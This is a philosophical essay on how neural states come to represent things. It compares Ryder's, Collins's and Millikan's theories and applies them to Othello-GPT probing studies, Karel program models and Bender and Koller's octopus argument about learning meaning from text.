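Most of a cortical cell's inputs come from other cortical cells, not from the senses. As each cell settles on a source, the cells' connections come to reflect the regularities among the sources. A cell that responds to tigers can then become active when only a twitching tail is visible, because other cells that respond to related things also excite it. In *Sinbad*, Favorov and Ryder (2004) describe a network of such cells as an inferential model of the outside world.

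Some psychological evidence fits the theory. Ryder cites experiments in which people were poor at learning that two features went together but became much more sensitive to the correlation when several features did. But Usher doubts that a real cell could follow the rule exactly, because it would have to divide by the number of its dendrites, which can change as the cell grows. Ryder's philosophical argument could still hold if SINBAD fails, as long as the cortex does something similar. According to Favorov and Kursun, in *Feedforward extraction of behaviorally significant information by neocortical columns*, the prevailing view is that the cortex selects features that are predictably related to their context.

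### Which causes belong to the template

Ryder takes a cell's template to be the kind that explains its present success at matching, not everything that made it fire while it was learning. Suppose a cell is gradually coming to respond to cats when a dog, seen in bad conditions, sets it off. One of its dendrites shifts slightly towards features of that dog, which makes the dendrites match less well overall, and later encounters with cats reverse the shift. The dog is part of the cell's causal history but, like the rock that fell in through the exit, it did nothing to bring about the present matching. Cats explain that matching, so the template is the kind *cat*, and when the cell fires at a dog it misrepresents the dog as a cat.

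If dogs had kept activating the cell until they explained its matching, it would have come to represent dogs. If both kinds continued to explain the matching, the cell would be what Ryder calls equivocal, treating two kinds as one.

This lets Ryder answer Fodor's case of the aeroplane that never flew over during a child's lessons about birds. The aeroplane played no part in shaping the child's state, so it isn't part of the template.

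Ryder also has to explain why the template is cats and not the whiskers and fur by which the animal recognises them. He raises this problem against Dretske's theory. If learning strengthened a state because it indicated cats, it also strengthened the state because it indicated the nearby signs of cats. Ryder argues that evolution favoured the cortex's matching rule because it leads cells to sources of correlation. A source usually has many signs, so a cell that responds to the source can still detect it when most of them are hidden. Each sign a cell finds also makes the others easier to find. A rule that merely linked pairs of signs would lack these advantages. Cells therefore have the function of corresponding to sources, and in *Models in the Brain*, a book outline, Ryder concludes that they don't typically represent the stimuli nearest to them.

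The theory still needs a limit on how far back in the causal chain a source can be. Strictly speaking, the ancestry of birds explains why beaks go with feathers, but the cell represents birds, not their ancestors. A source has to be the thing that has the correlated properties, even if something earlier explains why it has them.

### Usher's objection to biological function

Usher argues that Ryder's theory doesn't need evolution. Suppose a cell has come to respond to one kind of thing, K. With different random connections at the start, the same cell might have come to respond to another kind, L, and been just as useful for prediction. So having evolved to predict can't be what makes the cell represent K rather than L. Usher thinks it more plausible that such cells correspond to whatever they interacted with while learning.

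He is right that the general function doesn't select K, but on Ryder's account the template does that. The function determines which relations the model copies, such as shape rather than density, and which causes count as input, which excludes the rock at the exit. Something has to settle both, but it needn't be evolution. For the scale modeller, a human engineer does. For a neural network, the obvious candidate is the training procedure that its developers chose.

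Usher also objects that, on a historical theory, the retrained monkey cells, which switched from cats to long-legged animals, should probably still represent cats. If the theory's defenders appeal instead to the most recent training, he says, they are really relying on what the cells do now. Ryder can reply that a template is whatever explains a cell's current matching, so retraining changes the template by changing the explanation. That explanation still lies in the past, even though present performance determines what needs explaining.

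The two approaches differ on a thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson. Suppose that one structure in Davidson's brain fits elms and beeches equally well. According to *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, we can find out which trees shaped that structure, and so which of his beliefs are false. Neither kind of tree shaped the matching structure in Swampman, so nothing makes it about elms or beeches. We could still assign it content for convenience, based on what it fits and how he uses it. Usher, by contrast, thinks that Swampman means what anyone else means, provided he sorts things equally well.

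Neural networks make the case less fanciful, at least in principle. If a random number generator happened to produce the exact weights of the grid network, Ryder's theory would imply that the resulting network had no template, while Usher's would imply that it should be treated like any other copy.

### Collins's division of labour

A ship flies a yellow flag to warn others that it has yellow fever. The colour signifies the disease, and where the flag flies determines which ship the warning is about. Collins uses this example, from Michael Devitt, to show that one simple signal can have two aspects. Neither aspect is true or false by itself, but the whole warning is true if the ship flying the flag has yellow fever.

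Collins holds that every representation is about something and represents that thing as being a certain way. He calls these aspects "f-reference" and "f-predication", with "f" for "fundamental", to distinguish them from reference and predication in language. His structural preservation theory explains them separately. A state is about whatever caused it, and it represents that thing as having the property that corresponds to the state when we match the two structures. Collins credits the philosopher Peter Mandik with the initial idea that representation combines causation with isomorphism.

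He applies the theory to experiments in which monkeys felt two vibrations on the skin and signalled which had the higher frequency. Some brain cells fire faster as the frequency rises, so the order of the firing rates matches the order of the frequencies. Suppose 40 spikes a second corresponds to a vibration of 20 cycles a second, but on one noisy trial a vibration of 30 cycles a second produces that rate. The resulting brain state is about the vibration that caused it but represents that vibration as having a frequency of 20 cycles a second, so the state is false.

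Collins argues that the old difficulties with causation and isomorphism disappear if causation explains only reference and isomorphism explains only predication. A purely causal theory has trouble explaining error, because a state that simply represents its cause can't be wrong. A causal theory of reference alone doesn't have to explain error, because reference is never true or false. A purely structural theory has trouble picking out one target, because the same structure fits many things. That is not a problem for a theory of predication, since a predicate such as "green" also applies to many things.

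A state is about whatever caused it on that occasion, even if something else usually causes it. If a state normally occurs with cats but a dog causes it tonight, it is about the dog. Collins rejects the alternative, that the state is about cats in general or some absent cat, because it would require explaining mistaken reference as well as false predication.

Collins divides the problem of too many isomorphisms into two. The first is to determine which collection of things, with which relations, the structure corresponds to. Causal history narrows the choice, but we also need independent reasons for grouping the states as we do. For example, ordering a neuron's states by firing rate makes sense if the neuron fires in spikes, but not if its voltage changes gradually. The second is to determine which matching between the two collections is right. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Millikan, Collins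 appeals to biological function and argues that the right matching is the one the states have the function of respecting.

Function also has to help with the distality problem, which is to explain why a brain state represents a distant object and not something nearer on the causal path. When you see an apple, that path runs through light, the retina and the optic nerve. Collins expects that some of these links won't preserve the structure. For cases where several do, he argues that such states usually help an animal by fitting it to the world outside, not to its own nerves. He admits this is only a sketch.

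### How much work structure does

Robert Cummins also separates what a structure fits from what it is about, but he doesn't use causes to do it. In *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, Millikan explains that, for Cummins, a structure equally represents everything it is isomorphic to, but is about only its target, the thing it ought to match on a given occasion. Suppose a chess program builds a structure that fits a certain position. If the structure's job then is to match the current position in the game, that is its target, and any difference between the position it fits and the current one is an error. Elsewhere in the program, the same structure might have the job of matching the position before last.

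In an ordinary game, Cummins and Collins would agree, because the current position also causes the structure. They would disagree if someone knocked the program's camera so that it pointed at the next table. Collins would say the structure is about the neighbours' board, and may represent it accurately, while Cummins would say it is about the program's own game, and is probably wrong. Cummins's answer seems better here, since the program is about to make a bad move in its own game, but it depends on a definite task that sets the target.

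Millikan objects that a structure and a target together don't determine whether the structure is correct. With a suitable rule for reading it, the structure in the chess program could match any position on the board. She holds that the proper use of a structure by the process that uses it fixes both the target and the rule.

Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, asks whether isomorphism does anything in Millikan's own theory. A returning honeybee performs a dance that directs other bees to nectar. Shea imagines two ways in which the number of waggles in the dance might correspond to the distance:

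| Waggles | Orderly rule | Arbitrary list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

In the orderly case, the distance is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles. But if bees had always flown the distances in the arbitrary list, and had found nectar there often enough to survive, then on Millikan's theory the dances would mean those distances. The list is also an isomorphism in the mathematical sense, because any one-to-one pairing preserves some relation. Shea concludes that function alone fixes content, and that the isomorphism is a result of content being fixed this way.

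The orderly rule's one advantage over the list is that it can extend to a dance no bee has performed. Under the rule, six waggles would mean 50 metres, whereas the list has no entry for six waggles. Shea attributes this advantage to a single mechanism in the bees that works the same way for every dance, not to isomorphism as such.

We can make a similar argument about Ryder's theory. If each cell has its own template, history has already paired the cells with their sources before anyone compares the two structures. Likewise, in the grid network, the structure alone doesn't determine which corner 2 stands for, but the history does, because the secretary wrote 2 whenever a player marked the top left corner.

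Even after history has fixed what each element stands for, structure still determines how the network represents those elements as being related. History alone would give the network only a list of cells, which can't be right or wrong. The grid network also groups cells 2, 6 and 7 as a winning set, and that grouping becomes wrong when the club repaints its boards.

### The two game networks again

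Ryder's theory gives the two game networks different targets. The same regularity appears in both files, but lines on a grid explain it in one and sums explain it in the other. If the training procedure counts as a machine that models the sources of regularities in its data, the grid network's template is the club's boards and the sum network's template is a set of sums. Ryder's theory doesn't depend on comparing amounts of information, which couldn't give this result.

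Collins limits his theory to living organisms, but if we extend it to networks, it gives a different result from Ryder's. On Collins's theory, what activity represents depends on its present cause. If the grid network reads a new transcript from the digit club, its activity is about a game played with digits. The two networks therefore represent the same thing whenever they read the same transcript, and their training data can't make one's activity about boards and the other's about sums. So only Ryder's theory supports the claim that training history gives the networks different targets.

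Suppose a third laboratory trains a network on the two files shuffled together, so that every game appears twice. Lines explain the regularity in half of the examples and sums explain it in the other half, though either half alone would have been enough. Ryder's theory implies that the network is equivocal. But a cell that confuses cats with dogs makes false predictions, because cats and dogs behave differently, whereas a network that confuses lines with sums predicts every game correctly until someone repaints a board.

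The result also depends on the order of training. If the laboratory trains the network on the grid file until its predictions stop improving, and then on the digit file, the digit file will change the network very little, so the boards will explain nearly all of its success. If the order is reversed, the sums will explain nearly all of it. The two networks could make exactly the same predictions and still have different templates.

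Small contributions cause more trouble for Ryder's theory. If one transcript in a thousand came from the digit club, it helped the network slightly, unlike the dog, which hindered the cell. If every source that helped belongs to the template, almost anything a network learns from a large mixed collection will be equivocal. If only the main source counts, the theory needs a threshold, which Ryder doesn't supply. Collins avoids the problem, since each new transcript still comes from one club, but only by giving the training data no part in fixing what a state is about.

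### Text as a template

The training data of a text-trained model is mixed in this way on a vast scale, and it also consists entirely of descriptions. Ryder allows that a person working from photographs of the *Spirit of St. Louis* can build a model of the aeroplane. But if we put one of those photographs into the scale modeller, it will eject a small flat rectangle, which is a model of a piece of paper. The history is similar in both cases, since light from the aeroplane formed the photographs, but the design principles differ. The machine copies the shape of whatever enters it, while the person uses the photographs to work out the shape of the aeroplane.

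Pretraining looks more like the machine, since it fits the weights only to text. On this view, the text is the template, just as the paper is the template of the flat rectangle.

But a SINBAD cell also adjusts only to its own inputs. It receives no signal that a bird is present, yet Ryder counts birds as the template because they explain why its inputs are correlated. The words "thunder" and "lightning" often occur together in text, partly because storms produce both thunder and lightning and people write about storms, and partly because writers repeat the set phrase "thunder and lightning". Storms and writing habits are therefore both sources of the correlation.

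Ryder takes the template to be birds, rather than beaks and feathers, because he thinks evolution favoured the matching rule for its ability to find sources. Developers also selected next-token prediction, but it is less clear what for, so the template of a text-trained model could be either the text itself or the storms, cities and games that the text describes.

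## Othello move lists: a board, a program's memory or a set of rules

Othello is a useful test of these theories because researchers have trained networks only on lists of Othello moves and know where the lists came from. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. Four discs start in the centre, leaving 60 empty squares, so a list of at most 60 squares records a whole game.

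Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model to continue lists of Othello moves. These lists leave out most of what happens on the board. In their layout, if Black opens at C5 and White replies at C6, the disc on D5 changes from white to black and back to white, but the list contains only "C5 C6". A network has to make up for these omissions to predict legal moves reliably.

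### How Othello-GPT keeps track of the discs

Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. Each of the 60 squares is one token. The weights started out random, and the input did not specify which squares were neighbours. Li and colleagues trained one version on games that a program generated by choosing legal moves at random, and another on human championship games collected from two websites.

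| | Synthetic games | Championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Games used for training | 20 million | about 112,000 |
| How the moves were chosen | by a program, at random | by people trying to win |
| Top prediction illegal | 0.01% | 5.17% |
| Lowest error of a nonlinear probe | 1.7% | 9.4% |

An untrained network's top prediction was illegal 93 per cent of the time. The researchers trained another network on synthetic games after removing every game that opened at C5, a quarter of the tree of possible games. Its predictions were still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time, so memorising whole games can't explain the improvement.

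They then fitted probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activity, misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, did much better, as the table shows. On an untrained network, the nonlinear probes misclassified about a quarter of squares, so their success depended largely on the network's training.

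To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed its activity partway through the calculation until the probe's output for one square changed to a different state. They then let the network finish and compared its highest-ranked moves with the legal moves in the edited position. Over 1,000 ordinary positions, it averaged 0.12 mistakes, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Over another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The network therefore couldn't have been relying on memorized positions.

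Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work too if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) explains that this means labelling black discs as the current player's on odd-numbered moves and the opponent's on even-numbered ones. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that several studies agree that the network first updates its record of the position and then uses that record to predict legal moves.

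A high probe score can still be misleading if something much simpler would score nearly as well. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this on the synthetic version of the network. A record of who had played on each square and when, ignoring whether discs were later flipped, was enough to get about 80 per cent of squares right. The linear black-and-white probe got 74.5 per cent, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" got 98.6 per cent, so these player-relative labels provide the best evidence that the network follows the real position.

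Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, retrained seven language models on the same data. They found that a simple mapping could align one model's internal activity fairly closely with another's, with similarities between 69 and 97 per cent. Their stated aim was to find out whether the models learn the board's layout "up to isomorphism", which leaves open whether the models represent the board or something else with the same structure.

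### What the probes leave open

A program that plays Othello usually keeps the position in an array, with one number in memory for each square. When a disc turns over on a board, the matching number in the array changes, perhaps from 1 to −1. As with the cells and digits of the magic square, any label that fits the board also fits the array, so the same probe works for both. Li and colleagues could calculate the right labels with a program, without anyone looking at a board. Editing the activity doesn't show whether the network represents the board or the array either, because changing a disc and changing the matching number make the same moves legal.

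The move lists also fit more than one board. Othello's starting position looks the same after a half-turn or a reflection in either diagonal, so four ways of matching the tokens to the squares keep every legal game legal. Nothing in the lists indicates that the first player's discs are black.

A stricter definition of a world model doesn't rule out these rival interpretations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into movements. The network uses a floor plan as a world model if we can split its calculation into working out the robot's place on the plan and then choosing a movement from that place. The paper adds checks that the result isn't a trivial consequence of the data or the task. But we have to specify the world before applying the definition.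 If the Othello network meets it with a board as the world, it should also meet it with an array in a program's memory, because the array passes through the same states.

Probes can distinguish between rival candidates for what a network represents when those candidates differ in structure. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained a network on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant in which players turn over only the outermost two trapped discs. The same list of moves can lead to different positions in the two games. The network represented the games almost identically on squares where the games usually agree, and differently on squares where they often conflict.

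Another of their variants, "Iago", keeps the rules of ordinary Othello but scrambles the names of the squares. The probes for the two games had a similarity of only 0.03, but a single rotation raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random probes. When Chawla and colleagues fed the network an ordinary move list and rotated its activity partway through, it predicted the matching scrambled moves almost perfectly. The network had learned one structure for both sets of names. This is strong evidence about the structure, but it makes it harder to settle what the structure represents, because the names of the squares matter so little.

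### A program's array and the players' boards

In the synthetic data, an array in a computer's memory determined which moves were legal. In the championship data, boards did, though a computer's memory held the positions in any games played on screens. The networks trained on these datasets have different weights because the data differ. To isolate the effect of history, suppose a club plays on wooden boards, chooses its moves with dice, and by luck produces the same 20 million lists as the program. Networks trained in the same way on the two files would be identical, even though one file came from games on boards and the other from a program that used an array.

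Information doesn't give these twins different targets, because what a network's activity carries information about depends on where the list it is processing came from. If the list comes from the club, both networks carry information about discs on a table, even though one of them learned from the program's games. If it comes from the program, both carry information about an array.

Even for games played on a board, the network's activity carries slightly more information about the position that the move list and the rules imply than about the discs, if we count players' mistakes among the relevant situations. Suppose White plays C6 and forgets to turn over D5. The disc on the table stays black, but the move list and the rules imply that it is white, and the network's activity matches the implied colour. A program without bugs never makes this mistake, so its array always matches the implied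 position, and the activity carries the same information about both.

Ryder's test, based on whatever explains the network's success, does distinguish the twins. The program's lists follow the rules because the program updated an array and chose only moves that were legal given the array. The club's lists follow the rules because people turned over discs and looked at the result. So the template is an array for the program's lists and a set of boards for the club's.

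On Ryder's view, the source is the program's array, because it held the positions, just as birds are a source and their ancestors aren't. Someone might argue that boards are a source too, since the program's author was copying a game people play on them, but no particular board influenced any of its 20 million games. A better argument for boards is that the programmer designed the array to stand for one. The network might then represent boards indirectly, as someone can make a model of an aeroplane from photographs. But that would depend on what the programmer meant, which is a different kind of connection from the one Ryder describes.

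Some of this history leaves traces in a network. Li and colleagues changed the represented state of one square at a time and mapped how much each change affected a predicted move. In the synthetic network, almost the only squares that mattered were those that made the move legal. In the championship network, many others also mattered, presumably because good players consider the whole board. The researchers suggest that an experienced player could guess the synthetic network's goal from its maps alone. But a strong Othello program would also consider the whole board, so no one could tell from the maps whether the championship games were played on a wooden board or in a computer.

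### The game itself as the target

Perhaps the network represents the abstract game that boards and arrays have in common, rather than either one. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) takes this approach, treating the network's target as the process by which each move turns one configuration into the next, along with the restriction to legal moves.

One reason to favour this answer is that Othello is the same game whether people play it on a table, on a phone or by post. The answer also allows the network to be wrong about the position. After C5 and C6 it is Black's turn and D5 is White's, so a network that marks D5 as "mine" is wrong however the players are keeping track. The answer also covers move lists that the network makes up. If the network continues a game that nobody has played, there is no board or array for its activity to be about, but the rules still determine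 a position.

The view that the network represents the abstract game has the drawback of leaving causal history almost no role. All the isomorphic rivals share that game, so structure alone would settle what the network represents. On this view, the network never misrepresents a physical board on which somebody forgot to turn over a disc, because it doesn't represent that board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* also connects each token to a square by a convention that the network never received.

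Defenders could give history a role by pointing to the rules, which influenced both sets of lists. The championship players had learned them, and somebody wrote them into the program. Because the rules help explain the regularities in both sets, they are plausibly what the network's weights capture about Othello in general. The network's activity after a given move is less likely to represent the rules, because it varies from game to game while the rules stay the same.

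I think the abstract answer is the best one for a network that only continues move lists, because the rules define everything that matters about an Othello disc. Few other subjects can be defined so completely by rules. For example, an abstract pattern of distances gives a city's position relative to other cities but leaves out that people live there.

### Why prediction might favour tracking the board

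Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that predicting text can give a network's states a function that concerns something other than text. They start from the view that a state represents a thing if it carries information about that thing and a process of selection favoured it for doing so. Their argument about prediction has four steps:

- There are far more ways to describe the states of a domain than there are states. In Othello, many different lists lead to the same position.
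- A network could predict well by memorising lists, or by working out the position behind each list. Working out the position takes far fewer resources.
- Training therefore favours internal states that track the position.
- Those states acquire the function of carrying information about the position, and they are wrong when they don't match it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière add that predicting the next token better is mathematically equivalent to compressing the text more efficiently, and that the best compression of complex data follows the causal structure that produced it. They limit the claim to certain domains, of which games are the clearest case because they have fixed pieces and exact rules. In a later post, they call this claim more tentative than their argument from fine-tuning.

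The experiments partly support the third step. Removing a quarter of the possible games barely affected Othello-GPT, which is evidence against memorisation. But *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested how Othello models extrapolate from a small amount of information, and found that they tend to rely on the set of legal next moves. A network doesn't need to distinguish two positions with the same legal moves if it only has to predict those moves.

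The difference between such positions can still matter a few moves later. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares ordinary training with a "myopic" version that adjusts the processing of each token only to improve prediction of the next token. The myopic Othello network represented the board much less. It was also worse at predicting moves, so the comparison is confounded, but the result suggests that training selects for tracking the position partly because this helps predict later moves.

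The fourth step is less secure. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the function as carrying information about the Othello board. But the editing experiments they rely on used the synthetic network, whose training involved no board. Whatever selection favoured can be described equally well as tracking the board, tracking the array or tracking the position in the game. The argument can show that the network's states concern more than the sequence of tokens, but not which of these three things they concern.

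Coelho Mollo and Millière would probably not be troubled by this. They think traditional worries about whether content is determinate are misguided, because they want theories of content to explain how systems work, as scientific theories do. All three descriptions explain the network's predictions equally well. But they differ on whether the network has made a mistake when someone forgets to turn over a disc, and explaining mistakes is one of the main reasons for talking about content.

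### Robot programs with altered meanings

All of this assumes that the network tracks the position and that the probe isn't working it out from the moves. In principle, a powerful probe could receive only a record of the moves and learn the rules itself. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) presents a way to test for this.

Jin and Rinard used Karel, a teaching language in which short programs steer a robot around an eight-by-eight grid. The robot can move forward, turn left or right, and pick up or put down markers. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions. For each one, the training text gave five starting grids, the five resulting grids and then the program, but none of the grids in between. After training, the model could write a correct program for 92.4 per cent of new sets of grids.

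As the model wrote each program, probes could predict fairly well from its activity where the robot would be after each instruction, which way it would face and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. This worked even though the model had never been shown these intermediate states.

Jin and Rinard then changed what the instructions meant. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In another, every instruction had a new meaning, so "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They worked out where the robot would go under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict this from the same activity. If the activity held only a record of the instructions, a probe should have learned the new meanings as easily as the original ones.

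| Type of probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Small nonlinear | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Larger nonlinear | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The original meanings gave the best results with every type of probe. This counts strongly against the idea that the model stored only the text and the probes supplied the meaning. The most powerful probe's results also worsened the least when the meanings changed, as we would expect if it could do more of the interpreting itself.

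But the test works only because the altered meanings don't fit the rest of the data. Swapping left and right mirrors the robot's path, as long as nothing is in the way. Jin and Rinard left the obstacles where they were, so the mirrored robot sometimes hit some that the original robot missed.

Suppose we read each row of each grid from right to left, swapped east and west, and swapped left and right turns. Every program would still lead from its starting grids to its final grids, and every intermediate state would be the mirror image of the original. Swapping the old probe's outputs to match would give a new probe with exactly the same accuracy. Because fully isomorphic interpretations fit the data equally well, the control can't determine whether the model represents a world or its mirror image, or whether it represents a robot on a grid or the numbers in the simulator that generated the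 data. It can only rule out interpretations that fit less well.

### What the weights don't reveal

Externalism is the view that what a mental state is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet where a different substance looks and behaves just like water. Someone there who is exactly like you on the inside uses the word "water" for that substance, not for H₂O. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that if externalism is true of AI systems, interpreting one requires knowing about its environment as well as its internal computation. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) goes further, arguing that much interpretability research goes wrong by looking for content only inside the system.

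Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that two models with identical weights can differ in content. They imagine one model that is pretrained and then fine-tuned, and another that is only pretrained but ends up with exactly the same weights by extraordinary coincidence. In their view, the states that got their content from fine-tuning in the first model lack that content in the second. The twin Othello networks are a similar case, except that both were trained in the same way on the same lists and differ only in what produced those lists.

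If this is right, probing alone cannot fully reveal what a network represents, and records of where its training data came from are also evidence of what it represents. For Othello-GPT, those records are the researchers' account of how they produced the synthetic games and where they found the championship ones. Without that account, we could probably still work out from the weights that one network had learned from random play and the other from skilled play, but not whether a board had ever been involved.

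Chalmers suggests several ways for interpretability researchers to deal with this. They could study facts about the environment as well as the system, although these facts can be unknown or hard to specify. They could restrict themselves to "narrow content", which depends only on a system's internal states and which he thinks may be enough for many purposes. Or they could combine the two, using facts about the environment where they have them and descriptions elsewhere, such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water".

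For Othello, such a description might be "whatever holds the position that these moves produce". It fits the board, the array in the program's memory and the abstract game equally well, and it is all we need to predict the network's next move. But to decide whether the network is wrong about the game at a particular tournament table, we also need to know that the move list came from that table.

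## The octopus on the cable: how much of the world reaches a reader of text

Most text describes a far messier world than an Othello board. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) make an influential argument that a model can't learn what such text means from the text alone. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and connected by an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus that knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns taps the cable, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

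The octopus handles small talk well, because a reply only has to fit what came before. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said this when A described something in similar words. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and begs for advice, but the octopus can't offer any.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. That intent concerns something outside language. Form is the marks, sounds or bytes themselves. They conclude that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning, however much form it receives. They add that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a set of objects.

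The bear and coconut examples test what the octopus can do. When Bender and Koller gave A's plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's models give much better advice, but this doesn't settle what their internal states are about. On that question, Williams observes that the story is strongest if only causal or informational relations can connect a state with things outside language. The story also needs the unstated premise that no relevant relation of this kind runs from coconuts through the cable.

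Yet A writes about coconuts partly because coconuts grow on the island. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) say that training text arguably gives a model an indirect causal link to the world. The octopus has such a link too, so the premise has to be that this link is of the wrong kind, and the story doesn't explain why.

### A second pair of islanders

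Suppose C and D live on another pair of islands, joined by their own cable. No coconuts grow there, but pandanus trees do, and their fruit plays the same role in island life. C and D speak a dialect in which "coconut" means pandanus fruit, and other words also differ in meaning wherever they need to. By coincidence, C and D have sent the same strings as A and B, in the same order. A second octopus has been listening to them.

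If the octopuses began alike, they now have the same internal model. It fits both pairs of islands equally well, so its structure can't make it a model of one pair in particular. The question is whether an octopus's cable connection to one pair can make its model a model of that pair.

### How much meaning strings can reveal

The strings may still reveal a great deal. Bender and Koller apply their argument to a model trained on computer programs that never sees one run. One reply is that programmers include tests in their code, such as "assert x == 3", and these tests usually pass. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues analyzed how much an ideal learner could learn from such clues in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). The learner can ask an imaginary oracle whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it uses the answers to assign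 each expression a representation. A second program, without the oracle, must then determine from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in any given context.

This is always possible if an expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as in simple arithmetic. The learner goes through possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each equals the expression, and stops at the first that does. It stops at "8" for both "2+6" and "5+3", so it gives them the same representation.

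It can be impossible to learn what expressions mean from an oracle's answers when their values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of languages, each with a secret number that may be infinite. In context *n*, one expression is true if *n* is less than the secret number and false otherwise. If the secret number is infinite, the expression is true in every context, but the learner must stop after finitely many questions. If it has asked about no context beyond 1,000, it would have received the same answers had the secret number been 1,001. It therefore assigns the same representations in both languages, although the expression is false in context 1,001 of the second.

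The impossibility result holds only if the learner must answer perfectly across an unlimited range of contexts. If *n* has an upper limit, the learner can find the secret number quickly by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. The proof also assumes that an expression's value depends only on the surrounding text, never on the state of the world. Merrill and colleagues don't claim to have proved anything about English, though they expect it to be harder to learn than code.

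The later paper *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) gives a more encouraging proof that the probabilities of texts can reveal which sentences entail which. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. The simplest speakers the paper models choose at random among the sentences they believe.

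For example, suppose zero, one or two coconuts fell last night, with equal probability. A speaker who knows how many fell can say "at least one fell" or "at least two fell", if it is true, or end the message.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| At least two fell | At least one fell | 3.7% |
| At least two fell | At least two fell | 3.7% |
| At least one fell | At least two fell | 3.7% |
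| At least one fell | At least one fell | 12.0% |

After "at least two fell", the speaker is exactly as likely to say "at least one fell" as to repeat the first sentence. This equality holds only when the first sentence entails the second. It fails when the two sentences are swapped, because sometimes only one coconut fell.

Real speakers rarely choose at random, so Merrill and colleagues also consider speakers who balance being informative against being brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice described. If *p* is the probability of a text and "end" means that the speaker stops, a sentence *x* entails a sentence *y* exactly when

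*p*(*x*, *y*) / *p*(*x*, end) = *p*(*y*, *y*) / *p*(*y*, end)

If *x* entails *y*, saying *y* after *x* adds nothing, so it is as pointless as saying *y* twice. The proof assumes that the model has learned the probabilities perfectly, that speakers say only what they believe, and that listeners take in everything they hear. Merrill and colleagues estimate that a test based on simply counting sentences would need about 10¹⁰ sentences to work for four-word sentences, roughly the training data of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences.

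Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real language models. It detected entailment well above chance, but mostly in the opposite direction to the one predicted, with entailed sentences more likely than the theory says they should be. This is probably because people repeat themselves, for instance when they explain something. In samples of books, news, reviews and other text, between 0.24 and 1.88 per cent of sentences followed from the five before them, whereas Grice's ideal speakers would produce at most about 0.001 per cent. So real text does contain some information about entailment, but mostly not in the way the theory of ideal speakers predicts.

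None of this helps us choose between the islands. Sameness of value and entailment are relations among expressions, and both pairs of islands preserve them. "At least two coconuts fell" entails "at least one coconut fell" whichever fruit "coconut" means. The 2022 paper also proves that text probabilities can reveal any relation of meaning, provided that any two differing candidate interpretations assign different probabilities to some text. The two pairs of islands fail this condition because they produce the same text. The 2021 paper concedes that if meaning is a matter of which objects words refer to, a system can't learn it without some connection to the world besides text.

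### If the octopus came ashore

Anders Søgaard argues that the patterns among words are enough to settle what they refer to. He says these patterns are similar across languages because people talk about a fairly stable world. He imagines a radio that has a one-pixel camera and learns from talk programmes how people use colour words. The pattern among the words comes to match the pattern among the colours the camera detects. Unless some colours could be swapped without changing the pattern, only one matching fits, and the radio can find it without being told which word names which colour.

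Similarly, an octopus with a rich enough model could crawl up A's beach and work out which objects fit the messages about coconuts, though Bender and Koller said it couldn't. Some evidence suggests that text contains the structure this requires. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025) found that telling a text-trained model to "see" or "hear" makes its internal activity more like that of networks trained on images or sounds.

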